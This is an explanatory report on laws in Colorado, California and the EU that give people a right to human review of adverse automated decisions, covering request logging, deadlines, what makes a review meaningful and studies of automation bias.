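# Human review of adverse automated decisions: how requests are logged and what regulators ask to see

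## Adverse automated decisions and the right to ask for a person

Companies and public bodies use software to help decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or a welfare benefit. When the decision goes against someone, a growing number of laws let them ask for a person to review it. In the United States, consumer credit and health insurance have had procedures for disputing decisions since the 1970s. General rights, which cover many kinds of decision, are newer, and those in Colorado and California start only on 1 January 2027.

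An organisation that receives requests for human review has to keep track of when each one arrived, who handled it and how it ended. A running list of these facts is a review log. Compliance advisers often claim that regulators will ask for the log first. Testing that claim requires knowing which decisions the laws cover and whose work the log is supposed to document.

### Terms

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking, classification or recommendation someone uses to make a decision about a person. One example is a tenant-screening program that scores every rental applicant out of 100. Colorado and California call such software automated decision-making technology, or ADMT.

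An adverse decision denies, ends, reduces or materially worsens a person's access to something such as work, housing, credit or care, as when a property company turns down a rental applicant. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, in this case the property company. The developer is the software firm that sold it the program. The reviewer is the person the deployer appoints to look again at an adverse decision, such as a senior manager at the property company.

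"Adverse" and "automated" cover more than they may seem to. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the state's 2026 law on automated decisions, an adverse outcome can be a refusal or a loan on materially worse terms than similar borrowers get, if the difference is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to credit. The software doesn't have to be artificial intelligence. The employment law firm Littler notes that the law's definition includes many computational tools that employers were using long before the recent AI boom. The law excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that contain no machine learning and need a human to analyse them.

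### The recruiter, the reviewer and the complaints desk

"Human in the loop" usually refers to a person who takes part in the first decision, such as a recruiter who chooses whom to interview from a ranked list of candidates. The recruiter does this for every vacancy, without any candidate having to ask. A reviewer looks at a single case after a refusal, because the person concerned has requested it.

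A general complaint is different from both. An applicant who writes that the leasing agent was rude, or that the website crashed, wants an apology or a repair and may not dispute the decision. Some letters contain both a complaint and a request, and a deployer that files them all under "complaints" will miss requests it has a legal duty to answer.

Confusing the recruiter with the reviewer causes more trouble, because the recruiter's conduct can determine whether the law applies at all. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that software in California counts as ADMT only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employer whose recruiters meet that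 test is outside the ADMT rules, so those rules give its rejected candidates no right of appeal.

Colorado's threshold is lower. The system has to "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The state's newly adopted rules presume material influence even when a recruiter is involved, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article on recruiting that quotes the adopted text. The presumption applies if the software scores, ranks, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer looks at the result before or while deciding. The deployer can rebut it with evidence that whoever decided had independently analyzed substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise to do so.

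Staney relays a hiring example from the rules. A manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager hires the top name on the list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal.

An employer may therefore need separate records about the hiring manager and the reviewer. The first help establish whether the Act covers the decision, and the second help establish whether a rejected candidate who asked for a review got one. Even detailed records about the manager don't show what the reviewer did, and a review log normally won't cover the manager's part in the decision.

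### Laws that give a right to review

In American credit law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets consumers dispute errors in their credit files, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A borrower can use both laws to find out why the lender refused and have bad data fixed, but neither requires the lender to have a person reconsider the application. Federal law gives stronger review rights in health insurance. A 1974 law on employee benefits entitles members of most employers' health plans to a full and fair review when the plan denies a claim, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 added review by an independent outside body.

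The best-known general right to human review is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where an organisation may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If a bank clerk really weighs a credit score against other evidence, the decision is generally outside the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, so readers who rely on the article's exact wording may want to check its progress.

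Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, so the right to human intervention there predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaces Article 22 with provisions that allow wholly automated decisions more freely but keep human intervention as a safeguard. Parliament left ministers to bring most of the Act into force in stages, so the new provisions may not have begun to apply in 2025.

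California's regulations are part of the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they apply only to companies that exceed at least one of the law's three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. With some exceptions, a covered business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must either let people opt out beforehand and have the decision made another way, or let them appeal afterwards to a person with authority to overturn the result. A Californian who has had the chance to opt out may therefore have no right to a human review.

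Colorado's Act has no size threshold and also applies to nonprofits. It gives consumers no opt-out, but after an adverse outcome they have a right to correct wrong data and a right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

### How Colorado arrived at its present law

Colorado's first attempt, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was broader. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one, and its stated aim was to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, but the legislature replaced it about six weeks before that date.

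According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, the House passed it by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May, the Senate agreed to the House's changes by 34 to 1 on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the legislature dropped the 2024 law's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and duty of reasonable care. The remaining provisions mostly concern telling people what happened and giving them some recourse. A Colorado regulator who opens an investigation under the new Act will therefore have no compulsory impact assessment to ask for, which should make records of individual cases more important.

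The legislature left much of the detail to the Attorney General, who had to adopt rules on disclosure and human review by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the early timetable. The office took informal comments until 13 July, filed draft rules on 11 August and set a public hearing for 26 October. It issued a revised interim draft on 6 October. Staney reports that the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November but that they are not yet final. Much of the published commentary discusses the August draft, whose deadlines and definitions may no longer hold because the adopted text supersedes both drafts.

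Businesses objected to the short timeline. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, warned in September that its members might have two months or less to build compliance programmes once the requirements were settled. They had about six weeks between adoption and the start date. AFSA's letter also shows that the older credit procedures fall short of the new right. Lenders already send federal notices when they refuse credit, but human review needs qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence, and tracking and documentation of the work.

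In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The complaint about time is fair, but the Attorney General could do little about it because the legislature wrote the date into the Act. Crenshaw conceded that the department might lack the power to extend it.

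The Colorado Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, and a court has paused its enforcement while considering a challenge by the AI company xAI. As of early December 2026, no deployer has had to answer a request under the Act or California's ADMT rules, so evidence about how review works in practice has to come from older laws and other places.

### What Colorado covers and whom it exempts

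The Colorado General Assembly named seven "covered domains":

- education
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health-care services
- essential government services and public benefits

California's rules cover five of these domains but not insurance or government services. In employment, Colorado covers only relationships between an employer and an employee, so a freelance contractor whom an algorithm rejects has no claim. The Act does not cover advertising, content moderation, cybersecurity or fraud prevention. It also excludes the use of a tool that only summarises or organises information for a human, provided that the tool produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

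The Act applies less broadly in insurance and health care than the list of seven implies. Colorado already has a statute on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data, and an insurer subject to that statute counts as complying with the new Act in its insurance business. It must still follow the new Act when it hires staff.

Most hospitals, doctors and health plans are "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law of 1996, and the Act's main duties apply to them only in employment decisions. A health-care provider gets this exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. A hospital that uses ADMT to decide who qualifies for discounted care must still tell patients how to correct their data and, where applicable, how to ask for human review. Medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. For health-insurance coverage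 decisions that use AI, the National Law Review cites a separate Colorado law, HB 26-1139, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Schools and lenders also get lighter treatment. A school or college subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, can use its existing procedures for inspecting and amending records and for hearing appeals, if they offer a reasonable way to ask for correction and reconsideration. A lender can rely on its federal credit notice, but only if that notice also contains what Colorado requires. This changes only the lender's paperwork, so a borrower turned down with the help of a covered system can still ask for a person to review the decision.

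### One case from decision to record

Suppose that a woman applies for an apartment in Denver in February 2027.

1. Decision. A screening program attaches another tenant's eviction to her name and gives her 41 points out of 100. The leasing agent sees the score and turns her down.
2. Notice. Within thirty days the property company must send her a plain-language account of the decision and of the program's part in it, with an explanation of her rights and how to use them.
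3. Request. She writes back that the eviction belongs to someone else and asks for a person to look at her application again. Her letter starts the company's time limits for replying.
4. Review. A manager with the authority to reverse the refusal reads the court record and her references, sees that the program matched the wrong person, and offers her the lease. Had the eviction really been hers, the manager might have upheld the refusal, and she would still have had her review.
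5. Record. The company enters the request in its review log, with the dates, the manager's name and the outcome. Behind that entry it keeps a review file with the court record, the manager's notes and the written reasons. The screening program's own system log, which holds the inputs, the score and the software version, is a separate record, and the developer may be the one that holds it. Colorado's Act obliges the company to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision. The Act gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples of such records and does not mention a log of review requests.

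## What counts as a request, and the deadlines it starts

A request for human review is a message in which someone asks a deployer to have a person look again at a particular adverse decision. The Denver applicant's letter clearly meets this definition because she identified a decision about her and asked for a person to review it. The reason she gave will help the reviewer, but Colorado's August draft rules didn't require one. They only required deployers to let people explain what they dispute and send evidence, so someone who asks for a review without explaining why has still made a request.

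The Act itself sets the thirty-day notice and the right to a review. The rules set the daily procedure, and the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, covers it from the notice to the reply. A deployer has to check every draft detail given here against the adopted rules, 4 CCR 904-6 in the state's code. Rule numbers are a poor guide for this check because they have changed. Human review was Rule 7.7 in August and, as the letter from Crenshaw shows, Rule 8.7 in October.

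### The notice

An applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has little reason to ask for human review. The Act therefore starts with the deployer's thirty-day notice, and the August draft added detailed requirements for it. The notice had to give the principal reasons for the decision, and citing the company's "internal standards or policies" was too vague to count. It also had to describe the part people played in the decision. For instance, an employer might write that it gave the system's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores.

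If a score was a principal reason for the decision, the draft required the deployer to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The Denver property company would have to tell the applicant that she scored 41 out of 100 and that an eviction record contributed to the result, which would let her see that something was wrong. The draft also required deployers to name any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580, and to tell applicants what was missing from an incomplete application. A deployer that couldn't explain how its system had influenced the decision would be in breach, which is a serious risk for a company that buys a scoring product without learning how it works.

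Lenders thought this went too far. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) argued that the Act requires only a description of the decision and the system's role, and that disclosing exact scores and cut-offs helps people game or copy a credit model. AFSA wanted a standard sentence telling the borrower that an automated system had evaluated the application, along with the specific principal reasons that federal credit law already requires.

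Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, argued for more detail in a comment to the Attorney General, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. In Thornhill's view, an invitation to appeal is of little use unless people can identify the grounds for the decision, investigate what may be wrong and raise an objection that matters. The lenders' version might be enough for a simple error, since a borrower who reads "bankruptcy" and has never been bankrupt knows what to dispute. It would work less well when the system has inferred something about the borrower, who also needs to know which data the inference came from.

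### Channels, identity checks and time limits

Under the August draft, a deployer had to offer at least two ways of making a request, suited to how it normally deals with people. A deployer with a website or an app had to offer one of them online. The notice had to contain a clearly labelled link, plus a postal address or toll-free number for people who wanted instructions. People had to be able to make a request at any hour and in few steps, without having to open a new account. Somebody able to process the requests had to monitor every channel regularly.

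People used the same form to request access to their personal data, corrections to it, or a review of the decision by a person. Deployers have to separate these requests because each requires different work, even if one letter contains all three.

| Step | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the adverse decision | 30 days after the decision | Act |
| Instructions on using the rights, when a consumer phones or writes for them | 24 hours after receipt | August draft |
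| Details of the system and its data sources, when a consumer asks by post or email | 10 business days after receipt | August draft |
| Acknowledgement of a request for review, explaining what happens next | 10 days after receipt | August draft |
| Completed review and reply | 45 days after receipt | August draft |

Suppose the property company rejects the Denver applicant on 1 February 2027 and uses all the time these limits allow. It sends the notice on 3 March. She requests a review on 5 March, and the company acknowledges her letter on 15 March and answers on 19 April, eleven weeks after the refusal. The draft allowed no extension of the 45 days. It also set no deadline for consumers to request a review, so a request could arrive months after the notice.

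The draft also called for a "commercially reasonable" check of the requester's identity, one that took account of how sensitive the data were, what harm an impostor could do and what the check cost. Where possible, the deployer had to use information it already held. It couldn't charge for the check, and it had to pay the notary if it wanted a notarised statement. If the check failed, the deployer didn't have to act on the request, but it had to tell the person and explain how to fix the problem.

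AFSA pointed out that a channel that returns the data behind a credit decision is an attractive target for identity thieves, so its members would have to involve their fraud teams in routine requests. This risk justifies careful checks before sending anyone a credit file, but it is a weaker reason to delay the review, which the deployer can begin without disclosing anything. Delay would also be risky because the draft counted the 45 days from receipt of the request and did not pause the count during an identity check. The Colorado General Assembly's bill summary describes a violation of the law as a deceptive trade practice, which the Attorney General can pursue under the state's consumer-protection act.

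The consumer gets a reply at the end of the process. The draft required the reply to state whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision, what type of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered, and why the reviewer reached that result. The reasons had to address the evidence in the case, and a general description of how the scoring program works was not enough.

### The pause "where possible"

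After eleven weeks, the property company would probably have let the apartment to someone else. To try to address this, the August draft required deployers to suspend an adverse decision during the review "where possible".

The pause makes most sense when someone stands to lose something they already have. If an agency decides to cut a household's energy subsidy from 1 June and the household asks for a review in May, the agency can keep paying until the review is finished. The draft required the notice to give the date a cut takes effect, but it didn't require the notice to arrive before that date. A subsidy could therefore stop on the day of the decision, with the notice following four weeks later. The draft's wording leaves it unclear whether the agency would then have to restore the payments during a review.

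A refusal of something new is harder to suspend. AFSA gave the examples of a candidate whom an employer doesn't hire and a shopper who needs credit for a particular purchase. It also described lending at the till, where a customer gets an answer within seconds, sometimes from several lenders at once. A shop can't hold a sale open for 45 days, but the words "where possible" in the draft seem to exempt cases like this. AFSA also asked what a lender owes a customer who has already completed a purchase on worse terms than they should have been offered, which that exemption doesn't resolve.

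### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The words "to the extent" in the Act's limit on the right to review suggest a scale, so a deployer that can't afford a full reinvestigation may still owe a smaller review. The August draft listed seven factors for deciding how much is reasonable, and none of them was decisive alone:

- the type of review that the case requires
- how much harm the adverse decision does
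- whether the decision can be reversed
- how much a look at the available primary evidence would add
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

The deployer had to prove, with specific evidence, that a review was not commercially reasonable. Where the harm was "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. The deployer could rebut this only by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

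Two of the draft's examples show how much the answer can vary. In the first, a property company refuses to renew a low-income tenant's lease because its software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant's file lists rental violations, but investigators had found the tenant not at fault for some of them. The reviewer first asks what kind of review could change the decision. Rerunning the software wouldn't help because it would still lack the investigators' findings, so a person has to read the tenant's evidence. The reviewer then asks whether human review is commercially reasonable. The draft presumed that it was, because the tenant would lose housing.

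In the second example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till and is refused. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, finds that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, the human review could end there, even though the reviewer has not examined the evidence behind the score.

AFSA objected that it could find no definition of "basic human need" in Colorado law. It accepted that the term commonly covers food, shelter, clothing and medical care, but feared that the housing example would cover ordinary mortgages. The objection has some force, because someone refused a mortgage may still have a good rented home. The lease example is weak for a related reason, because it treats the loss of the lease as enough to trigger the presumption without discussing whether the harm is irreversible.

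The group also reported one member company's estimate that complying for adverse employment decisions alone would take four to six months and more than $200,000, for ten to fifteen covered decisions a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. The estimate is the company's own and covers notices and systems as well as reviews. Much of that cost would be hard to cite as a reason for refusing a request, because the draft's cost factor was the marginal cost of the review, and one more review costs far less than building the system.

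### What happened to the objections

AFSA asked the Attorney General to let lenders use their existing dispute, complaint and reconsideration procedures for human review. This seems reasonable provided the procedure gives the reviewer the required authority and evidence and can lead to more than an apology. AFSA also asked for confirmation that no reviewer has to be available at the moment of an instant credit decision. The draft's 45-day limit already implied this.

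The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments calling for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October. The same day, business groups from technology, banking and other industries urged the Attorney General to revisit the proposed rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their concerns included possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time for implementation.

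By then the Attorney General had made some concessions in the October draft. It narrowed the test of material influence, as AFSA had asked, and Crenshaw welcomed that change. It also recognised fixed cut-offs, consistently applied, as evidence against material influence, which AFSA had requested too. A lender that turns down everyone below a set credit score may therefore be able to show that its software's output didn't materially influence the refusal, in which case the applicant has no right to a review under the Act.

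The October draft kept a 45-day limit for some consumer requests and added a 15-day limit for telling consumers which third parties hold relevant data that the deployer lacks. On timing, the department offered only a statement in its cover letter that it would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind anyone and asked for staged dates, with human review among the first duties to apply. Crenshaw also considered the October rule on human review more prescriptive than the Act.

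The adopted provision that Staney quotes concerns the presumption of material influence. It doesn't show whether the November text kept the pause, the presumption for basic human needs or the deployer's burden of proof. A deployer needs the adopted rule itself to know whether the August wording survived or the objectors won on each point.

### California's appeal exception and Europe's one month

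In California, a business must offer an opt-out unless it offers a human appeal. Many businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because an opt-out requires a second process for anyone who asks, including people the software would have approved, while only people unhappy with the result would appeal.

Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's requirement doesn't apply to a system that a business uses solely to assess a person's ability to perform when making a hiring or admission decision, provided the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant may therefore have a right to a review in Colorado but no equivalent right in California.

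AFSA noted with approval that the deadlines in Colorado's August draft, ten days for an acknowledgement and 45 days for a reply, follow the timetable for requests under California's privacy law. Lenders already have systems built around those deadlines.

Article 12 of the GDPR sets a shorter basic limit. An organisation must tell the person what action it has taken on a request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. It can add two months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If it has reasonable doubts about the person's identity, it can ask for more information.

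An organisation that decides not to act must also, within one month, explain why and tell the person that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. It can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it must prove that the request is one or the other. Article 12 has no general exception for reviews that cost too much, so a European bank that must provide human intervention can't rely on the kind of balancing that Colorado allows.

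### Four hard cases

Suppose a man phones the number on his notice and says only, "Your computer got it wrong." He has disputed the decision but hasn't asked for a person to review it. He may want a review, a data correction or just to complain. The deployer should open a log entry during the call and ask him which he wants. If he wants a review by a person, the safest date of receipt is the date of the call, since he used a channel that the deployer gave him. If he only wanted to complain, the deployer can close the entry with a note and leave it out of its count of reviews. This makes the log slightly untidy, but sending him to a web form is worse, because the deployer would have no record of what he said if he later claimed to have asked in March.

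A job applicant who receives a notice about an incomplete application may send the missing licence without asking for a human review. Under the August draft, the employer didn't have to accept new information until the applicant asked for one. Few applicants will know that, so the employer should ask whether the applicant wants a review before filing the licence away.

It is unclear whether a consumer's own AI agent has the authority to make a request. The August draft's definition of identity checks referred to requests made by the consumer or a legally authorised guardian, and didn't mention other representatives. California's general privacy regulations allow a person or a business to act as a consumer's agent, but software is neither. However, an agent that fills in a form on its user's instructions is arguably only a tool, like an email program, in which case the request would be the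 user's own.

The deployer can avoid most of this argument by logging the request on the day it arrives and writing to the consumer at the address on file to ask for confirmation. The request keeps its original date if the consumer confirms it, and if nobody answers, the deployer has a record of trying to confirm it. If an agent sends the same request many times, one entry with the later messages attached is enough.

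An employer should open an entry for a request even when the job has gone to someone else. It should also note when it filled the post, because filling it after the request is much harder to explain than filling it before. The draft gave some support to the view that a filled vacancy leaves nothing to review, because it defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome and made reversibility a factor in what is commercially reasonable. But the employer has thirty days to send its notice, and many vacancies will be filled by then, so rejected applicants would seldom get a review if a filled vacancy always defeated the request. The employer may also have a similar opening, or be able to return the applicant to the pool for the next one, though the draft didn't settle whether that counts as changing the outcome.

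Refused requests are the ones deployers are most likely to leave out of their logs, since no review takes place. The draft might encourage this, because its list of compulsory records applied only "when a Meaningful Human Review is conducted" and so didn't cover refusals. Yet a deployer that refused a request because of cost had to prove its case with specific evidence, which is hard to do without a record of the request and of the deployer's reasoning at the time.

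The entry should distinguish between the grounds for refusal, because they have different consequences. After a failed identity check, the consumer can try again with better proof. A decision outside the Act, such as the rejection of a freelance contractor, carries no right to a review under it, and the deployer can explain that in its reply. A deployer that refuses because the review would cost too much needs figures for that review. The draft also listed fraud, abuse and impossibility as grounds for not acting, and required deployers to explain how to appeal against such a refusal. These provisions came under a heading about access to data and correction, so it was unclear whether someone refused a human review could appeal in the same way.

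## When human review is meaningful

Colorado's Act defines meaningful human review as review by a person whom the deployer designates and who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider relevant, available primary evidence and have enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

Crenshaw told the Attorney General that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override the decision. That summary omits the Act's provisions on evidence and information about the system, and its bar on defaulting to the system's output. Under Crenshaw's version, a trained manager could glance at a score and approve the refusal, which the Act's wording rules out.

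### What the Act requires of a reviewer

Authority is the easiest element to check from records. At the Denver property company, a customer-service agent who can only pass the applicant's letter to the leasing team can't override the refusal. A manager who needs a regional director's approval for every reversal arguably can't either, because the director makes the real decision. The company's job descriptions and software permissions would reveal both problems. An earlier case in which the reviewer changed a decision without needing anyone else's approval is even better evidence of authority.

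The Act doesn't define primary evidence. In the Denver case it would include the court record of the eviction and the applicant's references, whereas the 41 points are the program's conclusion from such material. A reviewer who rereads only the score has considered no primary evidence. The reviewer need only consider "available" evidence, which includes anything the applicant attached to her request but not documents that nobody holds. The company's document system may record which files the reviewer opened, but people sometimes open files without reading them. Written reasons that mention a detail found only in those files, such as the other tenant's date of birth, are stronger evidence that the reviewer read them.

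The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required reviewers to be trained in accuracy and objectivity in decision-making, the information the system considers, and the subject itself. They had to know enough to recognise when more evidence would help and to understand it when they got it. The draft also tied the required expertise to the stakes, so a reviewer of mortgage refusals would need to know more than a reviewer of store card refusals. A general video on data privacy would not be enough training to review mortgage refusals. Course materials would show what the training covered, and attendance dates would show whether the reviewer took it before the review.

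The rule against defaulting to the automated result is much harder to check because it concerns the reviewer's reasoning. A reviewer who opens the Denver file, sees a score of 41 out of 100 and clicks "uphold" has defaulted. Possible signs of this are forty completed reviews in an hour, the same paragraph of reasons in every file, or reasons that only restate the score. None of these is conclusive, because a reviewer may need only two minutes to see that an eviction belongs to someone else, and standard wording may be accurate when many applicants fail for the same reason.

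The last element is that the reviewer must be able to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it. The Act doesn't require anyone to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose. Most of the information has to come from the developer, which must give deployers a description of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for meaningful human review.

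Suppose the Denver screening program matches eviction records by surname and year of birth. A reviewer who knows this will immediately check whether the record belongs to someone else, but one who doesn't may assume the record is right and dismiss the applicant's letter as an excuse. The developer's manual would help show whether the reviewer knew how the matching worked, provided the company can also show that the manual covered the version in use and that the reviewer had access to it on the day of the review.

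### Independence, pressure and automated help

The August draft added conditions that aren't in the Act's definition. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* described the draft as going well beyond the statute, including on who is qualified to conduct a review.

The draft required an independent reviewer "whenever feasible", meaning someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The qualifier seems to allow for landlords with no employees, who could not comply. The draft didn't rule out the original decision maker's boss, so in the Denver case the leasing agent's manager could do the review, even if that manager chose the screening program and has reason to defend it. An organisation chart would show whether the reviewer met the draft's test, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewer had a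 reason to defend the program.

To give reviewers real authority, the draft barred upper management from steering them towards a result and required the deployer to protect them from retaliation. A company could break these requirements without interfering in any individual case, for example by telling its reviewers to keep reversals below a target or by moving a manager who reverses too many refusals to a worse job. The evidence would be in emails, bonus schemes and personnel files, and even a complete and accurate review log might show no sign of it.

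The draft also prohibited using ADMT to assist in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules keep a similar ban, along with the ten-day and 45-day limits. Staney doesn't mention the conditions on independence and retaliation, so a deployer should treat those as draft provisions until it checks the adopted text.

The ban makes sense if it allows the reviewer to examine how the software worked, but not to ask software to weigh the evidence and recommend whether to uphold the refusal. It can't require the reviewer to ignore the software, because under the draft, if a request suggested that the system had malfunctioned, the review could include correcting the system and using it to make the decision again.

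### The presumption that a score mattered

A person has a right to a review only if the system materially influenced the decision. The Act allows the Attorney General to clarify what "materially influenced" means with presumptions, examples and objective indicators, and the department has changed its presumption at least once since August.

In August the department proposed two standards for deciding when an output is more than a trivial factor and asked the public which to adopt. According to the law firm Seyfarth, both contained the same rebuttable presumption, which applied if three conditions were met. The output had to set a threshold, limit the options, or rank, score or classify the person. The decision maker had to have reviewed the output, or the deployer had to have used it to screen what the decision maker saw. The output also had to be consistent with the outcome.

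By October the department had chosen the second standard, which Crenshaw supported, but it had kept the condition about consistency. Crenshaw objected that this condition confuses correlation with causation. When a trained recruiter rejects a candidate for independent reasons, the presumption still applies if the software also scored the candidate badly, so an accurate tool triggers it more often than an inaccurate one. Crenshaw wanted the department to look instead at whether the decision maker has authority, understands the subject, independently reviews relevant information and can still approve, modify or reject the result.

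The objection is logical, but a rebuttable presumption determines only who has to produce evidence. The employer knows what its recruiter read and can ask the recruiter to write it down. A rejected candidate cannot find out, and without a presumption would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on consistency with the outcome. Instead, an employer can rebut the presumption by, among other things, showing that its decision was "not consistent with the ADMT output." This may not be the change Crenshaw hoped for. If an employer rejected a candidate its software recommended, the October presumption would not have applied, but now the employer must point to the disagreement.

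The rest of the rebuttal evidence concerns the person who decided, including how much time they had for their own analysis. Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes on the adopted rules, warns that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself. Useful evidence would include interview notes dated before the manager first opened the score. Time is easy to estimate from ordinary business records. A recruiter who spent two hours on 300 applications averaged 24 seconds on each, which will not look like substantial analysis whatever a policy document says about independent judgement.

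Many employers lack such records. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for twenty years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they chose a candidate, though companies routinely measured how fast they chose. Staney also cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Among those who used several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to and managing the systems had become a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said this work was in their job description or performance goals. The survey covered workers in general and didn't measure the quality of their decisions, but it suggests that employers may struggle to show who was responsible for questioning the software.

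An employer that relies on its records of the original decision to refuse a request for review takes a considerable risk, even if the records are good. If the Attorney General rejects the rebuttal, the employer has also failed to provide the review. When the evidence is weak, doing the review will often be cheaper than arguing about whether the law requires it.

Staney points out that the presumption helps determine whether the ADMT Act covers the tool but doesn't settle whether anyone discriminated. An employer that rebuts the presumption and falls outside the Act can still be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination law.

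### The tests in California and Europe

The technology trade group CCIA (2026) urged Colorado in July to tighten its definition of material influence, because California's rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose hiring manager interviews every candidate and also sees the AI scores may fall outside California's rules, but in Colorado it is covered by default and has to produce evidence to show otherwise.

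European regulators apply a similar test to human involvement in the original decision and to human review afterwards. The main guidance is *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, which the EU's data protection authorities adopted through their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement takes the original decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the oversight is meaningful, not a token gesture. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who reviews a fully automated decision afterwards must also have the authority and capability to change it, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

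| | Colorado: review after a refusal | Colorado: rebutting the presumption | California: human involvement | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Approve, modify or override the decision | Carry out one's own review | Make or change the decision | Change the decision |
| Evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | Substantial information other than the output | The output and any other relevant information | All the relevant data |
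| Knowledge | Training, and information about the system | Subject-matter expertise | How to interpret and use the output | Competence |
| Time | Not specified | As much as is reasonably necessary | Not specified | Not specified |

The last row is a weakness in the Colorado Act's definition of a review, which doesn't require the deployer to give the reviewer enough time. The 45-day limit only prevents the deployer from taking too long. A reviewer with authority, training and a full file may still default to the score if there are fifty more files to finish that day. Colorado could treat lack of time as evidence that the reviewer defaulted, but it would have to support that argument with workloads and timestamps.

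### Experiments on automation bias

All these tests assume that a person with the right powers and information will notice when the software is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, suggest that people often don't.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from a generic AI system that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, although their own prejudices still had an effect.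 In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that they need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

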